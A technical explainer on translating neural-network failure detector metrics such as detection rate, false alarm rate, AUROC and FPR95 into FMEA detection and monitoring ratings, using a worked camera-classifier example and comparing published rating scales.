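# Translating failure detector metrics into FMEA detection ratings

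## Detection ratings and failure detectors

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process can fail, working out what each failure would lead to, and deciding which ones need action first. In its common form, each entry has ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. The detection rating shows how likely the existing checks are to catch the failure, with 1 as the best and 10 as the worst.

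If the product contains a neural network, one of those checks may be a failure detector, a runtime mechanism that scores each network output and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers mostly report the performance of these detectors as areas under curves or as error rates at a fixed reference point. A safety engineer cannot enter these metrics directly into the worksheet, which requires a detection rating from 1 to 10. Given a threshold and enough information about the test, the engineer can convert only some of them into a usable detection rate.

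### The FMEA row

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the generic standard for the method. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". The team divides the item into elements and states what each element is supposed to do. For each failure mode it then identifies the existing detection methods and controls, the local and final effects, and the causes. In a worksheet this gives one row per failure mode. For a camera classifier in a vehicle, a row might look like this:

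| Column | Content | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | How the component fails | Classifier labels a pedestrian as a roadside object |
| Effect | What follows for the system and the people around it | Vehicle brakes too late |
| Cause | Why the failure occurs | Lighting conditions rare in the training data |
| Severity (S) | How bad the effect is | 1 to 10 |
| Occurrence (O) | How often the failure is likely to arise | 1 to 10 |
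| Detection (D) | How likely the checks are to catch it | 1 to 10, with 1 best |

The entries depend on which level of the system the team is analysing. BSI's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006) explains that a failure effect at one level may be a failure cause at the next level up. The wrong label is the classifier's failure mode, but it would go in the cause column in an analysis of the braking system.

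Teams often multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) describes the usual practice, in which the team starts with the rows that have the highest products and redesigns something, tightens a control or improves detection. For example, a row with S = 9, O = 4 and D = 8 has a product of 288. If the team adds a failure detector and lowers D to 4, the product drops to 144, although the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. If D is set too low, the row therefore falls further down the list than it should. Multiplication is only one way to rank rows. IEC puts the risk priority number in an informative annex, along with an alternative calculation and a matrix method.

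*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) proposes an FMEA of the whole clinical workflow around a machine learning model, followed by a quality management programme that targets the highest-ranked risks.

Sources disagree on how finely to divide the failures of a neural network. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the road vehicle safety standard, argues that faults in a learned component can only raise its error rate, so there is only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) instead gives each module and each output its own set of failure modes, plus a generic "unknown" mode if the designer wants one. The finer division is more useful for a detection rating, because a single row for "incorrect output" would combine failures that have different consequences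 and that can differ in how easily a detector catches them. To illustrate the difference in consequences, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts missing a pedestrian with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the vehicle's behaviour at all.

Not all published FMEAs of AI systems include ratings. The AI-FMEA table by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, lists causes, detection signals and engineering controls for each failure mode. For drift in the input distribution, the signals include shifts in the embeddings and errors on sentinel cases. These entries identify what to monitor, but D depends on how often the signal appears when the failure occurs. Schmitt and colleagues do use ratings, but for the eleven steps of a development pipeline, where a typical control is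 a data validation step that catches corrupt records before training. The rows considered here concern wrong outputs of a finished component in operation.

### From a score to an alarm

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism for a classifier. A confidence scoring function g assigns a number g(x) to each input x. If g(x) is at least τ, a chosen threshold, the system passes the classifier's output on. Otherwise it filters the output out. The score can be as simple as the highest class probability the network produces, or it can come from a separately trained model.

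In this notation a high score means confidence, and the alarm comes when the score is low. Other work uses scores for which high means suspicious. The two conventions are interchangeable, since s(x) = −g(x) turns a confidence score into a suspicion score and the threshold changes sign with it. From here on, a high score means suspicious:

raise an alarm if s(x) > t, and accept the output otherwise.

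*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) distinguishes selective classification, which rejects flagged samples, from misclassification detection, which labels every output "correct" or "error". The counting is the same in both cases, but an alarm improves safety only if the system can react to it. Ferreira and colleagues list reactions such as switching to a simpler controller, handing over to a human driver and emergency braking. They point out that a handover can be dangerous when there is little time, as can emergency braking on a motorway.

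Evaluating a detector requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Jaeger and colleagues use a failure label that equals 1 when the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 when the two agree. A large part of the literature uses a different label. Work on out-of-distribution detection, the search for inputs unlike the training data, usually tests whether a detector can separate one data set from another, regardless of whether the classifier labels the images correctly. Because a classifier can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one, a result against the outlier label is not a detection rate for failures. Ferreira and colleagues cite their own earlier benchmark, in which most out-of-distribution detectors produced many false positives and false negatives when the target was the model's actual errors.

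### The four outcomes, with a running example

The example that follows, and that returns throughout, is invented. A team tests a camera classifier on 100,000 independent inputs, meaning separate scenes and not neighbouring frames of one video. The classifier is wrong on 2,000 of them. A failure detector runs alongside at one fixed threshold. Each output is either wrong or correct, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, which gives four possible outcomes:

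| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | 1,504 detected failures | 496 missed failures | 2,000 |
| Output correct | 4,900 false alarms | 93,100 correct acceptances | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,404 | 93,596 | 100,000 |

If the detector catches a failure, the system has a chance to react. Otherwise, the failure passes downstream and is treated as normal output. A false alarm rejects a good output and reduces availability, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines as the capability of a product to provide its stated function on demand. In the normal case, the detector correctly accepts a good output.

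The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm:

1,504 / (1,504 + 496) = 1,504 / 2,000 = 75.2%.

The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm:

4,900 / (4,900 + 93,100) = 4,900 / 98,000 = 5.0%.

Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither would change if failures became twice as common but looked the same to the detector. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 4,900 out of 6,404, or 76.5%. This share is high because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

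Plain accuracy is not useful here. The detector classifies 94,604 of the 100,000 outputs correctly (94.6%), but one that never raised an alarm would classify 98,000 correctly (98%) and catch no failures. Ferreira and colleagues give the same warning about accuracy for any unbalanced data set.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate should be reported together because one threshold, t, determines both. Lowering t adds alarms on both wrong and correct outputs, so neither rate can go down. The operating point at this threshold is (75.2%, 5.0%). The detection rate alone does not show how many false alarms came with it, and a detector can reach 100% detection by raising an alarm on every output.

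Some publications give the counts directly, so no conversion is necessary. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a runtime monitor for a driving perception network caught 29 of 31 silent failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 nominal scenarios. However, the failures came from challenging scenarios and the false alarm count from ordinary ones, so the two figures do not form an operating point measured on one mix of inputs, and the monitor's false alarm rate in difficult conditions is unknown. The paper also attributes missed detection to a gap in the specification, whose rules covered the confidence and consistency of detections, so the 93.5% rate does not apply to failure modes outside those rules.

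### What a rating needs and what a metric averages

A detection rating applies to one failure mode in one system, at the threshold the product will use. Published metrics often average over multiple failure modes, systems or thresholds.

Averaging over thresholds is the more visible case. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports AUROC, the probability that a random failure is scored as more suspicious than a random correct output, and the area under the risk-coverage curve. The latter is the failure rate among the r most confident decisions, averaged over every r from 1 to n, where n is the total number of decisions. In the running example, n is 100,000 and the threshold in the table corresponds to r = 93,596. That threshold contributes one of the 100,000 terms in the average, and many of the others describe a system that rejects nearly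 everything.

Averaging over thresholds makes sense for researchers who want to know which scoring method is better in general, because a comparison at one arbitrary threshold could favour either. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve as the main metric for this purpose, but add that some applications may call for a single working point instead. An FMEA is such an application. The lack of an agreed metric adds to the difficulty. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) finds little consensus, and reports the area under the curve together with the false positive rate at 80% recall, where many others use 95% (FPR95).

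Averaging over failure modes is harder to spot, because it also affects figures at a fixed threshold. The 75.2% in the example pools all 2,000 failures, so any failure mode with 496 cases or fewer could have gone completely undetected without changing any number in the table. To fill in an FMEA row, the team has to sort the failures in the test set by mode and count the detections within each one. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* separates fault detection, which establishes that at least one failure mode is active, from fault identification, which establishes which ones are. A detector that only does fault detection is enough for a rating, as long as the testers know afterwards which failure mode occurred.

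The result also depends on the classifier. Some detection methods change how the network they monitor is trained, and therefore which errors it makes. Jaeger and colleagues note that a method that makes the classifier worse may add failures that are easy to detect, which raises the method's AUROC. A published score is therefore at best a rough indication of how the same method will perform on another network.

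### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has nearly opposite meanings in functional safety standards and in research on failure detectors. In ISO 26262, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, diagnostic coverage is the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. Schneider Electric, following the broader standard IEC 61508, describes it as the fraction of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect. If dangerous failures occur at rate λ and the diagnostic coverage is DC, detected dangerous failures occur at rate λ · DC and undetected ones at rate λ · (1 − DC).

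In selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of outputs the system keeps. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines it as the fraction of samples whose confidence is above the threshold, whether or not those samples are failures.

In selective prediction, coverage is the share of inputs for which the detector raises no alarm, so a detector that never raises an alarm has 100% coverage and detects no failures. In the running example, this coverage is 93,596 / 100,000, or 93.6%. A safety engineer who mistook it for diagnostic coverage would expect about 6 in 100 failures to go undetected, but about 25 do.

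To avoid the confusion, "coverage" on its own does not appear in what follows. The terms are these:

| Term used here | Names elsewhere | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Recall; true positive rate | 75.2% |
| False alarm rate | False positive rate | 5.0% |
| Acceptance rate | Coverage, in selective prediction | 93.6% |
| Diagnostic coverage | Coverage, in functional safety | No value |

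The last row has no value because diagnostic coverage is based on hardware failure rates, and the example only has counts of wrong outputs in a test. The detection rate is its nearest counterpart. The names in the middle column apply when failures are the positive class. Ferreira and colleagues follow this convention and count a rejected invalid input as a true positive. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, correct outputs are the positive class, so a "false positive" is a missed failure.

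## What the detection scales measure

The failure detector in the running example catches 75.2% of the wrong outputs. Its detection rating depends on the scale, because FMEA teams use several scales from 1 to 10 that measure different things. Catching 75.2% rates a 3 on two published scales and a 10 on another, and has no fixed rating on the classic scale.

The table compares three scales level by level. The classic wording comes from Mississippi State University's *Suggested Evaluation Criteria for Severity (S)*, which also covers occurrence and detection. The in-service wording comes from Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale*. The percentages come from *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, in which the FMEA team redefined the levels to suit the hospital process.

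| Level | Classic scale: likelihood that current controls detect the failure mode | In-service scale: kind of check that detects it | Intensive care scale: share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost impossible, no known control | None, not detectable in service | Under 10% |
| 9 | Very remote | Possibly an offline unplanned test | 10–20% |
| 8 | Remote | Most likely an offline unplanned test | 20–30% |
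| 7 | Very low | Possibly an offline planned periodic test | 30–40% |
| 6 | Low | Most likely an offline planned periodic test | 40–50% |
| 5 | Moderate | Possibly an online planned periodic test | 50–60% |
| 4 | Moderately high | Most likely an online planned periodic test | 60–70% |
| 3 | High | Possibly online automatic continuous monitoring | 70–80% |
| 2 | Very high | Most likely online automatic continuous monitoring | 80–90% |
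| 1 | Almost certain | Online automatic continuous monitoring | Over 90% |

### The classic scale

The classic detection scale describes each level only with an adjective. The occurrence scale in the same Mississippi State University document also gives failure rates, such as 64 per million for O = 3, 12,500 for O = 6 and 50,000 for O = 7, so a measured error rate can be placed on it. If all 2,000 wrong outputs in the running example belonged to one failure mode, the error rate would be 20,000 per million. This lies between O = 6 and O = 7, and the rule is to take the higher number, so the rating would be O = 7.

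There is no such lookup for the 75.2%. One engineer might call it a high likelihood of detection (D = 3) and another a moderate one (D = 5), without either misreading the scale. The document's rule for disagreements is just to average the ratings (in its example, a 2 and a 6 become a 4) or talk until everyone agrees.

The classic scale is also written for checks that find a fault before the product reaches the customer. Anderson (2001) includes a column for manufacturing in which D = 1 means automatic inspection of 100% of the parts with routine calibration and maintenance, D = 6 means manual inspection of 100% of the parts with go/no-go gauges, and D = 10 means no inspection. These percentages are the share of parts inspected, not the share of faults detected, since an inspector can look at every part and still overlook half the faults.

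The current automotive version is more explicit about timing. It appears in the AIAG-VDA handbook, the joint FMEA manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group and the German automotive industry association. In the design FMEA, D depends partly on how mature the test method is and when the test takes place. An errata sheet, the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), gives the corrected wording for D = 7, which describes a new, unproven test method scheduled early enough for the manufacturer to modify the production tools before release. An alarm that goes off in a customer's car doesn't fit this scale naturally, because by then it is too late to change the production tools before release.

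### Scales with percentages

Some teams attach numbers to D. On the intensive care scale in the table, the running example's 75.2% falls between 70% and 80%, so D = 3. *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* (2016) uses slightly different bands, with 76–85% for D = 2, 56–65% for D = 4 and 0–5% for D = 10. The example is just below the band for D = 2 and well above the band for D = 4, so D is again 3.

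The medical physics scale in the FMEA by Mercolli and colleagues gives a very different rating. The scale comes from Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine and is based on the probability that a failure goes undetected. In the 2022 preprint, this probability ranges from below 0.0001 at D = 1 to above 0.2 at D = 10. The detector in the example misses 24.8% of failures, so its rating is 10, the same as with no detector.

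The published version of the same work, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024), instead reserves D = 10 for failures that the process detects in at most 20% of cases. On that reading, a detector with a 75.2% detection rate would not receive the worst rating. Both versions refer to the same table in the task group's report, so at least one of them must be wrong. The preprint is more plausible because the two ends of its scale are consistent, whereas the journal text puts near-certain detection at a probability of at least "0.99%", which is clearly a slip.

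The ratings of 3 and 10 differ because the scales divide the range differently, not because they disagree about the detector. One scale assigns D = 10 to any check that misses at least one failure in five, so its other nine levels distinguish between checks that miss fewer. The intensive care scale spreads its levels evenly from 0% to 100%. A detection rating is hard to interpret unless the worksheet also identifies the scale.

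### Detection in service

A scale for detection in service seems a better match for a runtime detector. On the Accendo Reliability scale, the level depends mostly on the kind of check. Offline unplanned tests get levels 8 and 9, planned periodic tests get 4 to 7, and online automatic continuous monitoring gets 1 to 3. Each kind has levels for "possibly" and "most likely" detected, and continuous monitoring also has one for plain "detected".

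A failure detector runs continuously, so it belongs at levels 1 to 3 almost by definition. An engineer could argue for "most likely" and D = 2 if the detector caught 75.2% of failures, and for "possibly" and D = 3 if it caught only 20%. An offline periodic test that reliably finds a worn part would get D = 6. This ordering makes sense for faults that persist, because continuous monitoring finds them sooner, but it is a poor measure of how many wrong outputs a detector misses.

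Anderson also has an in-service column, but it uses only words, from "almost certain" to "almost none", so the 75.2% is as hard to place there as on the classic scale.

*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* includes the response in its detection scale. Level 1 requires almost certain detection and automatic prevention before a dangerous situation arises. Level 3 is for automatic detection that fails in some edge scenarios, and level 4 is for automatic detection whose sensitivity depends on conditions. At level 7, people often notice the failure only after a near miss, and at level 10, no mechanism detects it in time. These descriptions suit a failure detector better than the names of test types do, but they contain no rates either. Detection is optional in this method, and the laboratory case study did not quantify it.

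### The monitoring scale

The 2019 AIAG-VDA handbook introduced FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), a separate analysis for faults that arise while the customer is using the product. According to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, it replaces occurrence with a frequency rating (F) and detection with a monitoring rating (M). The team examines whether the system or the user detects the fault, and what happens next. A good response can prevent the effect or make it less severe, so it can change the severity that the team has to consider. A design without any monitoring or response components does not need an FMEA-MSR.

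Like the handbook, SAE International's standard J1739, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021), covers the supplement alongside design and process FMEA.

A runtime failure detector belongs on the M scale, which runs from 1, "reliable", to 10, "not effective". M covers both how well the monitoring works and whether the response comes in time, which the classic scale does not separate. At M = 5, for example, the automated system or the driver can respond to the detected fault within the allowed time in very many operating conditions. "Very many" is no easier to convert into a percentage than "moderate". The handbook refers the team to Annex D of ISO 26262-5, the hardware part of the standard, to determine how effective the monitoring is.

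The rule about time is much firmer. M is 10 if there is no monitoring, or if monitoring and response do not occur within the fault-tolerant time interval. The first edition of the handbook used the "fault handling time interval" instead. In ISO 26262, this is the time the system takes to detect a fault and react to it, so the rule compared a duration with itself. The Japanese Standards Association errata of June 2020 correct the term.

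The errata also change "maximum" to "minimum" in the definition, so the interval is now the minimum time from the fault to a hazardous event if the safety mechanisms do not act. If a fault can cause a collision after 0.5 seconds at high speed and after 2 seconds at low speed, the interval is 0.5 seconds. Under the old wording, a team could have used 2 seconds and given a good rating to a response that comes too late at high speed. A detector whose alarm and response take longer than the interval gets M = 10 regardless of its detection rate.

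### Diagnostic coverage is only an analogue

Annex D of ISO 26262-5 lists safety mechanisms for hardware elements and grades the diagnostic coverage that each can typically achieve as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). IEC 61508 uses the same three figures. The detection rate in the running example resembles diagnostic coverage mostly in form. If it were a diagnostic coverage, it would count as low, because it is above 60% but below 90%.

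For a hardware element, let λᵢ be the rate at which dangerous fault i occurs per hour and dᵢ the share of these faults that the diagnostics detect. Then

DC = Σ λᵢdᵢ / Σ λᵢ.

For a neural network, let nₖ be the number of wrong outputs of kind k in the test and dₖ the share of them that raise an alarm. Then

detection rate = Σ nₖdₖ / Σ nₖ.

The two formulas have the same form, but their weights come from different sources. The hardware weights are failure rates from reliability data on the component, such as how often a memory cell fails. In the second formula, the weights depend on which inputs the testers collected. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong outputs occurred by day, when the detector catches 90%, and 800 at night, when it catches 53%. The detector then catches 1,080 + 424 = 1,504 of them, or 75.2%. If the vehicle drives mostly at night and only 400 of every 2,000 wrong outputs occur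 by day, the same detector on the same classifier catches 360 + 848 = 1,208, or 60.4%. Hardware failure rates also vary with temperature and load, but engineers have established ways to account for this, including tables. No comparable tables exist for the errors of a particular network on a particular road.

Hardware faults can also last longer than wrong labels. A diagnostic test that misses a permanently stuck memory bit on one pass may find it on the next. A wrong label may last for only one camera frame, so a check that runs once a minute will almost always come too late to find it.

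Redundancy is another example. Two identical processors rarely suffer the same random fault at once, so comparing their results is an effective way to detect one. But if a neural network makes a mistake on an image, an identical copy will make the same mistake, even though the hardware is working correctly, and comparing their outputs will not reveal it. Annex D's coverage figures are for mechanisms that deal with hardware faults, so they cannot be applied to these mistakes.

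A measured detection rate can still be evidence of how effective the monitoring is, but the team has to justify any M rating it bases on that number. It should record the number as a detection rate on a stated set of inputs, not as diagnostic coverage.

### Multiplying ordinal ratings

All of these scales are ordinal: the levels have an order, but the distances between them have no fixed size. D = 8 is worse than D = 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Across the preprint's medical physics scale, D increases tenfold while the probability of missing a failure increases at least 2,000-fold.

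The main objection to the risk priority number is that it multiplies ratings rather than the quantities they represent. Multiplying the frequency of a failure, the share that the checks miss and the harm done by each miss would give the expected harm. A product of ratings would rank the rows correctly if each rating were proportional to its quantity, and for detection this is sometimes nearly true. On the intensive care scale, D = 10 means that more than 90% of failures go undetected, D = 5 means 40–50% and D = 2 means 10–20%.

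Occurrence is a different matter. On the Mississippi State University scale, the step from O = 3 to O = 8 takes the failure rate from 64 to 125,000 per million. The frequency rises almost 2,000-fold and the rating less than threefold. Combining this scale with the intensive care scale for detection gives the following counterexample:

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 (64 per million) | 8 (125,000 per million) |
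| Detection | 10 (under 10% detected) | 3 (75.2% detected) |
| Risk priority number | 270 | 216 |
| Undetected failures per million | At most 64 | 31,000 |

The failures in the two rows are equally severe, but almost 500 times as many get through in row B. Row A still has the higher product, so a team working down the list would deal with it first.

The product is also unevenly distributed. It can take only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and none between 900 and 1,000. Mercolli and colleagues mention problems with the distribution of values and ask whether multiplying the three ratings is meaningful, but still use the product in their own example.

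The case for the risk priority number is mostly practical. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a presentation of the machine learning FMEA by Schmitt and colleagues, one speaker defends the number as an indication of estimated risk that lets a team compare defects. The speakers claim no more than that, and say a formal hazard and risk analysis is still necessary. Using the number for a rough first sorting of several hundred rows seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats 270 and 216 as measurements.

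There is also some evidence that errors in the individual ratings can cancel out. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* compares ratings from a radiotherapy clinic's own data with published expert values for wrong or inaccurate contours, the outlines that staff draw on a patient's scan. The clinic's data gave a detection rating (D) of 10 and an occurrence rating (O) of 10, whereas the published values were 5 and 6. The clinic had recorded every instance, including trivial ones such as a missing slice outside the irradiated region, so typical severity was much lower, at 1 to 3 instead of 6.2. The products of the three ratings were close, at 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 for the clinic and 5 × 6 × 6.2 = 186 for the experts.

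That helps someone who only needs the product, but the example should worry anyone who has to justify D, because the rating doubled when the clinic counted minor errors as failures. The same could happen with a neural network if one test team counts every misplaced box as a wrong output and another counts only missed pedestrians. The ratings also depend on each other. According to the clinic's paper, which cites Task Group 100, a detected failure may differ in severity from an undetected one.

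### Action Priority

The AIAG-VDA handbook replaced the risk priority number with Action Priority, a lookup table. The team looks up the combination of severity, occurrence and detection ratings to get a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity has the most influence, followed by occurrence and then detection. The table does not require the rating levels to be equally spaced, because each combination can have its own entry. It can also keep very severe failures near the top of the list even when the other two ratings are good, which multiplying the ratings does not guarantee.

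FMEA-MSR has its own table for severity (S), frequency (F) and monitoring (M). One entry assigns a low priority when S = 9, F is 2 or 3 and M = 1. The original label for this level of monitoring was "Reliable – High", which the Japanese Standards Association errata shorten to "Reliable" so that nobody takes the entry to include monitoring that is merely good. A team that wants a low priority through this entry needs to justify the best monitoring rating for its failure detector.

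Action Priority fixes the arithmetic but still depends on correct ratings. If a team sets D or M too low, it will look up the wrong entry, and nothing in the table will reveal the error. Because the table has only three outcomes, a detector can also improve noticeably without changing the row's priority, while a small change in the rating can move the row across a boundary.

### Ratings in published FMEAs of machine learning

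Published FMEAs of machine learning components give little help with choosing D from test results. Schmitt and colleagues' template has columns for severity, occurrence, detection and the risk priority number, all used as in an ordinary process FMEA. However, they fill in only the pipeline step, the failure mode, the causes and the current best practice or process control, so each team has to supply its own detection rating.

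The template lists controls a team could use, but not how effective they are. For the deployment step, one listed failure is that poor monitoring leaves a decline in performance undetected, and the proposed mitigation is to log predictions, monitor the model continuously and set up alerts. In the Torc presentation, the speakers describe the paper as conceptual and say they have been working on a proof of concept with a real model. They also say that the FMEA will not determine how rigorous the mitigations need to be. That has to come from the safety goals of the whole system, which a team could then use to derive performance targets for the model.

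Schmitt and colleagues also cite *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019), which they describe as an FMEA of a classification model with an automated driving case study. This is closer than a pipeline analysis to the failure modes of a finished component, but they do not mention a detection rating in their description.

The medical imaging example by Mercolli and colleagues does contain ratings. It has three causes for a faulty model prediction:

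| Cause | O | S | D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The D of 10 is deliberately pessimistic, because a clinic that knows nothing about the model's robustness has to expect wrong outputs that nobody notices. The D of 3 assumes that a model will produce a recognisably faulty output when the input is outside its valid range. This assumption would need testing, since neural networks often give confident, normal-looking answers to unsuitable inputs. It is also a strong claim on a scale where a miss rate above 20% already means D = 10. According to the paper, the values are illustrative and nobody should use them as a reference for a real FMEA.

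The same paper suggests lowering D in a second round if physicians reliably catch the model's mistakes, and a failure detector could justify a similar reduction. But the detector from the running example misses more than 20% of failures, so on the preprint's scale D would stay at 10 and the product at 240, even though the detector would flag three out of four wrong outputs. On the intensive care scale, the same detector would lower D to 3 and the product to 72.

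Neither Torc's template nor the medical imaging example uses a measured detection rate. The same is true of some work outside machine learning. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?* analyses weekly checks on the multileaf collimator, the device that shapes the beam in a radiotherapy machine. The team had 16,855 tests from 11 machines, so it could calculate occurrence directly by dividing the number of failed tests by the total. For detection, it started from an expert rating of 4 for the monthly checks and lowered it by 2, reasoning that weekly checks are four to five times as frequent and that much more likely to find a failure.

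## Converting AUROC and false positive rate at fixed recall

Once a team knows which class the paper treats as positive, it can convert FPR95 directly into an operating point, which gives the detection rate that the numerical scales require. AUROC cannot be converted this way, because two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

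A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It starts with both rates at 0%, where no output raises an alarm, and ends with both at 100%, where every output does. The running example, with 75.2% detection at 5.0% false alarms, is one point on such a curve.

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the pair probability defined earlier. A detector that ranks every failure above every correct output has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of about 0.5. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.954 for a score that predicts an audio classifier's errors. The wrong output therefore has the higher score in 95.4% of pairs of one wrong and one correct output, but this does not mean that the score catches 95.4% of the errors.

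The difference is easy to see by counting pairs. The running example has 2,000 wrong and 98,000 correct outputs, which makes 196 million pairs. An AUROC of 0.95 means that 9.8 million of them are in the wrong order, but not which ones. Consider two extreme detectors:

- Detector A gives its highest scores to 4,900 correct outputs, followed by all 2,000 failures and then the remaining correct outputs. Each failure ranks below 4,900 correct outputs, so 2,000 × 4,900 = 9.8 million pairs are in the wrong order.
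- Detector B gives 1,900 failures higher scores than any correct output, and the other 100 failures lower scores than any correct output. This puts 100 × 98,000 = 9.8 million pairs in the wrong order.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95. At a false alarm rate of 1%, A catches no failures and B catches 95% of them. To catch 99%, A needs a false alarm rate of 5%, while B has to reject every correct output.

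AUROC does put a lower limit on the detection rate, because a missed failure always scores lower than a false alarm. Every pair of a missed failure and a false alarm is therefore in the wrong order, and the share of such pairs cannot exceed 1 − AUROC:

(1 − detection rate) × false alarm rate ≤ 1 − AUROC.

Rearranging gives

detection rate ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / false alarm rate.

An AUROC of 0.95 guarantees a detection rate of at least 75% at a 20% false alarm rate and at least 50% at a 10% false alarm rate. At 5%, the guaranteed minimum is zero. An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees at least 80% detection at a 5% false alarm rate. These minimums hold for any distribution of scores, but only on the test set used to measure the AUROC, and they are often too low to be useful in an FMEA.

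### Normally distributed scores

A more specific answer requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose that the scores of correct outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of failures follow one with mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random failure score and a random correct score then has mean d and variance 2, so

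AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) includes a proof of this formula and uses it in reverse, to simulate scores with a chosen AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.95, d is √2 × 1.645 = 2.326.

At threshold t, the detection rate is Φ(d − t) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−t). To detect 90% of failures, the threshold has to be 2.326 − 1.282 = 1.044. At this threshold 14.8% of correct outputs also raise an alarm. The same calculation gives the other false alarm rates in the table:

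| Detection rate | False alarm rate at AUROC 0.95 | False alarm rate at AUROC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 14.8% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 24.8% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 50.0% | 16.8% |

The running example lies on the curve for an AUROC of 0.95. Its detector could therefore catch 99% of failures, but only by rejecting 49,000 of the 98,000 correct outputs. On the intensive care scale, the detector could get any rating from 10 to 1, depending on the threshold. With an AUROC of 0.99, the detector would reject far fewer correct outputs at each detection rate, but the AUROC still would not determine which detection rate the product will have.

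Verbal labels for AUROC do not convert it into a detection rating. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) proposes "strong" for values from 0.85 to 0.95 and "very strong" for 0.95 to 0.99. These labels resemble "high" (D = 3) and "very high" (D = 2) on the classic detection scale, but they describe how well the score ranks outputs, not how many failures the detector catches.

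### Confidently wrong outputs

In practice, failure scores may be more spread out than the scores of correct outputs. If the standard deviations are σ₀ for correct outputs and σ₁ for failures, with means μ₀ and μ₁, the formula becomes

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)).

Suppose that failures have twice the standard deviation, a ratio that *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) also uses to illustrate unequal spread. To keep the AUROC at 0.95, the mean failure score has to rise from 2.326 to 1.645 × √5 = 3.678. The two detectors then compare as follows:

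| | Equal standard deviations | Failures with twice the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 75.2% | 84.5% |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 24.8% | 34.9% |
| False alarm rate at 99% detection | 50.0% | 83.5% |

With the wider spread, the average failure is easier to recognise, so the detector catches more failures at a low false alarm rate. But about 3.3% of failures now score below the average correct output, compared with 1.0% when the standard deviations are equal. To catch 99% of failures, a team has to set the threshold low enough to include most of these, and at that threshold most correct outputs also raise an alarm.

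A failure gets a low suspicion score when the network is highly confident in a wrong output. Such failures are common when the score is based on the highest class probability. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) explains that this probability can be high for errors as well as for correct predictions. The network outputs the class with the highest probability, even when that class is wrong. In *ViLU* (2025), Lafon, Karmim and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that labels an American Eskimo dog as a Siberian husky with high confidence.

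Other errors occur on images where several classes seem about equally likely, and these are easy to flag. If a test set contains both kinds of error, the failure scores will be widely spread. The detection rate then rises quickly at first, as the detector catches the errors on ambiguous images, but catching the last few percent of errors produces many more false positives.

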